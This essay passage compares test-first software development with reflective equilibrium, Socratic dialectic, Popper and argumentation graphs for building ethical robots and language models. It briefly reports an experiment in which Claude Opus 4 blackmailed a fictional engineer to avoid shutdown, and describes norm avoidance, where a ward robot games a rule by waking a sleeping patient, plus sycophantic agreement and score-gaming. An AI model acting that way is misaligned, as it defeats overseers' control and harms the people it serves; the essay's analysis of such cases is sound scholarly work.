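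This is a fair defence of the method, but it won't reassure people who share a ward with the robot. Colleagues can argue with a philosopher who reaches a monstrous conclusion, but a robot may act on one within hours. Developers should probably have some tests that they never change, including one against killing at random. Such tests break Scanlon's rule against settling any judgements in advance, so a team that puts safety first can't follow reflective equilibrium completely.

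Members of a team can also each reach an equilibrium without agreeing with one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which each member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. Five nurses who each revise their own tests may therefore still need a vote or a manager to decide what goes into the shared suite.

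### Delphi

Machine ethicists have used Rawls's ideas before. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* describes how reflective equilibrium inspired a search for a principle to resolve conflicts between duties. Delphi, a much larger project, is a language model that predicts people's moral judgements about everyday situations.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) bases Delphi, its model, on a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, before he developed reflective equilibrium. A philosopher would show moral cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgements. Rawls never carried this out. The Delphi team trained their model on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white Americans working online. It matched people's answers to new examples 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a now old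 model that had no such training.

By 1971, Rawls thought that ethics had to "work from both ends", with principles correcting judgements as well as the other way round. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't do this. They measured how far the objection about prejudice applies to it by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi wrongly rejected 1.3% of the statements, and about 6% of those about people's social and economic status. When the statements used "should have" instead of "have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. The difference suggests that Delphi had partly learned how the world treats poor people, as well as how people think it should treat them.

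The team tried two remedies. One was to collect questions that Delphi had answered badly in a public demonstration, many about social justice, and train it on people's answers to them. This cut errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. The approach is much like adding a test for every bug users report, and it improves the judgements without introducing a principle.

The second remedy, a hybrid system, is closer to reflective equilibrium because it weighs particular judgements against general rules. It breaks a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" into parts, collects Delphi's judgements on them, adds verdicts from ten moral rules such as "do not kill", and looks for the most consistent combination. It can reject a judgement that doesn't fit. But it handles one situation at a time and doesn't revise the ten rules, so it would apply a bad rule again in the next case.

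Researchers also disagree about what Delphi's answers mean. An earlier paper on the system, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), describes its aim as purely descriptive and notes that prescriptive conclusions would require further arguments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a system that generalizes from individual judgements to new verdicts is a model of normative ethics, even if its makers call it descriptive. The reply is right about how people would use such a system, because someone who asks whether to do something and is told "it's wrong" will take the answer as advice rather than as a survey result.

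### Brophy's proposal for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, thinks developers of language models already use something like wide reflective equilibrium without calling it that. The text a model first trains on contains people's raw moral reactions. Human ratings of its answers are closer to considered judgements. The behaviour the model learns serves as its principles, and written rules such as Anthropic's constitution serve as background theories.

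Constitutional principles are a doubtful match for background theories. Brophy's table lists them under both moral principles and background theories, but Daniels's constraint requires a background theory to have support of its own, and a constitution contains whatever its developer chose to include. Brophy concedes that, for the model, the constitution is a set of instructions and not an independently verified theory.

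The more useful part of the proposal concerns revision. Brophy criticises developers for using a fixed constitution to correct the model without also using hard cases to correct the constitution. Developers would instead draft principles with help from experts and the public, ask a varied group of people to judge the model's behaviour in specific scenarios, and compare both with ethical theories, law and psychology. Where these conflict, they could revise any of them. A program would monitor how well the model's judgements fit the written principles, and people would review persistent conflicts.

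OpenAI already does some of this, because it sometimes changes a rule in its Model Spec when a model has learned to break it. This counts as reflective equilibrium if the model's behaviour showed OpenAI that the rule was bad, but not if OpenAI changed the rule merely because it was hard to train, which only makes the test easier.

Brophy's main example is an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Brophy calls this a disequilibrium, but it is a poor example because nobody thought the case was a reason to permit blackmail. The judgement and the principle agreed, and the model violated both. The ordinary test cycle handles this correctly by keeping the test and changing the model. Two-way revision is more useful when developers don't know whether the principle or the judgement is wrong, such as when a rule about respecting patients' choices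 requires a model to accept a refusal that most nurses would question.

The monitoring program would also have to measure coherence, and Brophy warns that turning a complex moral theory into a score could oversimplify it. Training the model to raise the score would make the score weaker evidence, as it would with the criteria in *MoReBench*.

Brophy accepts that the designers do the reflecting in this process, not the model. The same is true of test-first development. When a programmer replaces two exceptions with a rule about assumed risk, the program doesn't come to see why the man on the bridge differs from the people on the track, so only the programmer could be reaching an equilibrium.

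## Is test-first development a form of Socratic dialectic?

Welsh also compares test-first development with *Socratic dialectic*, the question-and-answer method that Socrates uses in Plato's early dialogues. Someone makes a claim, often a definition of a virtue. Socrates gets them to agree to further statements, then shows that these contradict the claim. Scholars call this the *elenchus*, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation".

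Test-first development resembles Socratic dialectic in that a single case can show that a rule is wrong. But Socrates keeps looking for cases that the latest rule gets wrong, whereas Beck's cycle ends when the list of tests is empty.

### The friend who wants his weapons back

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, a rich old man called Cephalus tells Socrates that money is most useful because it lets a good man die without having cheated anyone or left a debt unpaid. Socrates asks whether justice is then simply telling the truth and returning what one has received. Suppose a friend lends you weapons, goes mad and demands them back. Socrates presumes everyone would admit that you should not return them, or tell him the whole truth in that state. Cephalus agrees and leaves to attend a sacrifice. His son Polemarchus takes over the argument, which then goes through several rules:

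| Rule | Objection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth and return what you have received | The friend has gone mad | Replace the rule |
| Give everyone what is due to them | The weapons are, in a sense, due to the mad friend | Say that good is due to friends and harm to enemies |
| Help friends and harm enemies | People misjudge each other, so their friends may be bad and their enemies good | Count as friends only people who both seem good and are good |
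| Help good friends and harm bad enemies | Harming people makes them less just, and justice cannot do that | Give up harming anyone |

Most of this exchange resembles test-first development. The mad friend is a failing test, because the rule gives the wrong answer in a case where people agree on the right one. A ward robot that returned belongings on request would fail much the same test if a delirious patient asked for his pocket knife. When Polemarchus proposes a new rule, Socrates checks it against the weapons case again, which is a regression test. Polemarchus then adds a condition to his account of friends to repair it, much as an author adds an "unless" clause to a SLEEC rule.

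Unlike the earlier objections, the last one is a general argument. Socrates points out that harming a horse makes it a worse horse. He infers that harming people makes them worse in the virtue proper to people, which is justice, and that a just person cannot use justice to make others unjust. A team could write a test for the conclusion, such as one that checks that a robot guard does not hurt a burglar it has caught, but somebody would first have to accept the argument. The argument is doubtful, since a broken leg harms a man without making him any less just, but Polemarchus concedes without raising this objection.

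### Where the comparison fails

Socrates invents his objections in reply to a rule he has just heard, whereas a programmer who writes the test first has not yet seen the rule. Socrates could hardly have asked about misjudged friends before Polemarchus mentioned friends.

The trolley program ended with the rule that the agent should throw the switch if fewer people are on the side track. A reader might notice that this rule counts people on the tracks, not people in danger. If the five people on the main track could easily step aside and the one on the side track were trapped, the program would kill the trapped person to save five people who did not need saving. Beck's cycle allows this case to be added, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for it.

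Donald Davidson's *Plato's Philosopher* notes that Socrates usually insists that people believe what they tell him. When Protagoras offers to accept a premise "if you wish", Socrates angrily refuses, because he wants to test Protagoras himself, not a supposition. A program has no convictions to examine, and the programmer may not believe the rule either if it came from a client. A language model can say it accepts an objection, but a sycophantic model would accept a bad one too, so its agreement is weak evidence.

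Finally, Socrates wants a definition, and Benson (2009) notes in *Socratic Method* that he often begins by asking what some virtue is. By the end of their conversation, Socrates and Polemarchus have established at most that justice is not helping friends and harming enemies, and Socrates asks what else it could be. The developer of the ward robot can stop much sooner, because the robot can handle the knife correctly without a definition of justice. But a rule against returning weapons to delirious patients would still let the robot hand a drunk man his car keys.

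### Which belief is false?

In 1983, the scholar Gregory Vlastos pointed out a gap in Socrates' reasoning. *Socratic Philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the debate that followed, illustrates it with another of Plato's dialogues, in which a young man called Charmides accepts three statements:

- p: Sound-mindedness is restraint.
- q: Sound-mindedness is always a fine thing.
- r: Restraint is not always a fine thing.

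Socrates and Charmides reject p because q and r together imply that it is false. But the argument only shows that the three statements cannot all be true. Charmides could have kept p and decided instead that restraint is always fine. Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". *Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* says that the method shows people that they are wrong but not which premise is false.

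Vlastos first suggested that Socrates relied on two assumptions. One is that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it. The other is that Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent, since they have survived so many arguments. If both are true, Socrates has no false moral beliefs, because a false one would contradict some of his others. Any premise he accepts is then true, so the other person's claim must be false.

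Richard Kraut objected that Socrates had only a finite number of arguments, so he could not be sure of defeating someone who kept giving up a different premise. Kraut also thought the problem was smaller than Vlastos supposed, because every argument starts from unproven premises, which can be good enough if they are compelling and nobody has a reason to doubt them. Vlastos conceded that only one dialogue, *Gorgias*, supports the first assumption. In the dialogues Vlastos thought Plato wrote earlier, Socrates just picks premises so reasonable that he sees no serious risk of anyone taking them back.

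Benson thinks that Socrates treats the claim and the premises as equally credible, because he requires only that the other person believe each of them. On this reading, an elenchus can show that someone's beliefs conflict, and so that they lack the wisdom they claim, but it can't show which belief is false.

A failed moral test raises the same problem. Suppose that a patient who does not know what day it is asks for the pocket knife he handed in. The test expects the robot to keep the knife and call a nurse, but the robot hands it over. At least one of these is wrong:

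- The code, which may have no exception for confused patients.
- The stub, which may have left out the patient's confusion. The code might have made the right decision if it had received that fact.
- The expected answer. People often lose track of the day in hospital, and he may only want to peel an orange.

A programmer can check the stub by reading what it sent. It is harder to tell whether the code or the expected answer is wrong, because debugging can show why the robot returned the knife but not whether it should have. In Beck's cycle the programmer assumes the fault is in the code, just as Socrates assumes it is in the claim. The best defence of this habit, which Vlastos fell back on, is to use premises that nobody would want to take back. The expected answers in Welsh's obvious cases meet that standard, but the one in Footbridge does not.

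Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith suggest that Socrates trusts some premises partly because they have survived repeated testing. A test's expected answer can earn trust in a similar way, but only if people have tried to challenge it. Running the test many times is not enough, because it can run without anyone asking whether the expected answer is right.

Davidson warns that making our beliefs consistent can reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it, because we may drop a true belief and keep a false one. Likewise, a programmer who changes good code to satisfy a bad test ends up with a worse robot, even though it passes every test.

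### Popper and falsification

Highstead and colleagues link test-first development to a different philosopher, Karl Popper. Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a general scientific theory, but a single observation can refute it, so scientists should try hard to refute their theories. The comparison is partly right, because a thousand passed tests cannot prove that a moral rule is right in every case, while one failure shows that something is wrong.

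In Popper's account, scientists start with a theory and look for an observation that might refute it. In Beck's cycle, the first test fails because there is no code yet, so the failure refutes nothing. The programmer then writes code to pass that test, so passing it is poor evidence for the rule. Rehan's hidden tests are closer to Popper's idea.

Scientists also face a version of Vlastos's problem. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was not following its predicted path, they could have rejected Newton's theory of gravity or supposed that there was an unknown planet. They supposed a planet, and telescopes found Neptune. A team that suspects that a test's expected answer is wrong has no such observation to make, so it can only consult more people, cases and arguments.

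### Arguments that attack each other

*Formal argumentation*, a branch of AI, comes closer to dialogue. Developers represent arguments as points in a graph and draw an arrow from each argument to any that it attacks. In simple cases, a computer can then apply two rules:

- Accept an argument if nothing attacks it, or if every argument that attacks it has been rejected.
- Reject an argument if an accepted argument attacks it.

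In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) propose using this method to give machines moral advice. Their advisor, named after Pinocchio's conscience, Jiminy Cricket, stores the norms of several stakeholders, such as a device's manufacturer, its users and the law, because the stakeholders cannot be consulted on every decision.

An earlier paper, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2018), by Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, gives the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where this is illegal. Three of the arguments are:

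- A, from the law: a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should alert the police.
- B, from the teenager: if the marijuana is for a medical purpose, one cannot infer that smoking it is illegal.
- C, from the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the computer accepts it and therefore rejects B. That removes the only objection to A, so the computer accepts A, and the house should alert the police. Without C, it would have accepted B and rejected A.

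B is an *undercutting* attack. It leaves intact the premise that the teenager is smoking marijuana, but blocks the inference that this is a crime. Socrates' example of the mad friend likewise blocks the inference from having borrowed the weapons to having to return them.

The full example also includes the parents, who want to handle the matter themselves, and the manufacturer, which wants to protect its customers' privacy. Their arguments and A attack each other, so there are two defensible positions, one that includes calling the police and one that doesn't. The advisor needs a ranking of values to choose between them. Even with legality ranked first, one method of comparing the positions favours calling the police and another leaves a tie. The graph makes the dispute clear, but somebody still has to choose the ranking and the method that determine whether the teenager is reported.

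The 2023 advisor deals with conflicts in up to four steps. In the main example, a smart speaker overhears evidence of a serious threat to the public.

1. The advisor works out what each stakeholder's norms require. If the results are compatible, it can stop there.
2. It puts everyone's arguments together and lets them attack each other.
3. It combines the norms themselves, which can produce new arguments. The manufacturer's norm is that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and a legal norm is that businesses in Norway must follow a data protection law. Together they imply that the manufacturer must follow that law.
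4. It applies rules about whose norms take priority. Here the law outranks the users when there is a serious threat. This defeats the users' norm about privacy, so the speaker reports the threat.

More discussion does not always bring agreement. In this example, the third step raises the number of conflicting pairs of obligations from two to five.

The advisor resembles dialectic more than a test suite does. An argument defeated by an objection can be reinstated when another argument answers that objection, and the advisor can explain its advice as a series of objections and replies. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders have to predict the morally sensitive situations. The advisor can weigh the objections it is given, but it cannot come up with new ones, as Socrates does with the mad friend. If nobody had thought of medical marijuana, for example, argument B would not exist.

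If people have to foresee the situations anyway, they could settle the disputes before anyone uses the device. In a shorter summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply that stakeholders can change during a device's lifetime, and that the advisor records who supported each decision.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses advisors of this kind to supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. An algorithm helps build the advisors by extracting the reasons that can make a norm lapse or bring it back into force. Alcaraz also identifies *norm avoidance*, in which the agent learns to game the norms. For example, a ward robot that may not enter a room while the patient is asleep might learn to wake her by making a noise outside the door, so that the norm no longer applies.

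### Searching for new counterexamples

Dialectic could supplement a test suite with someone who keeps looking for loopholes. Each time the rule changes, a nurse who did not write it could read it and try to break it. If the rule is "Return belongings unless the patient is delirious," the nurse could ask about a patient who is lucid but suicidal. If people agree on what the robot should do, the case becomes a permanent test.

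Highstead and colleagues suggest that AI search algorithms could also produce tests, and a language model could generate hundreds of strange requests for belongings overnight. People would still have to decide the expected answers. To save them time, the program could first show them the cases in which two plausible versions of the rule give different answers.

Socratic questioning can continue indefinitely, but a hospital may need its robot by spring. The team could release the robot after searching for a month without finding any new failures, and continue searching afterwards.

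Sometimes no rule will last that long. Benson counts 21 people in the dialogues whose claims to wisdom Socrates examines. None turns out to be wise, and only seven come to accept their ignorance. Others revise their answers or leave angrily. Software teams are used to revising their answers, but if every rule about pocket knives fails within a day, they should admit that they have no rule and let the robot call a nurse.
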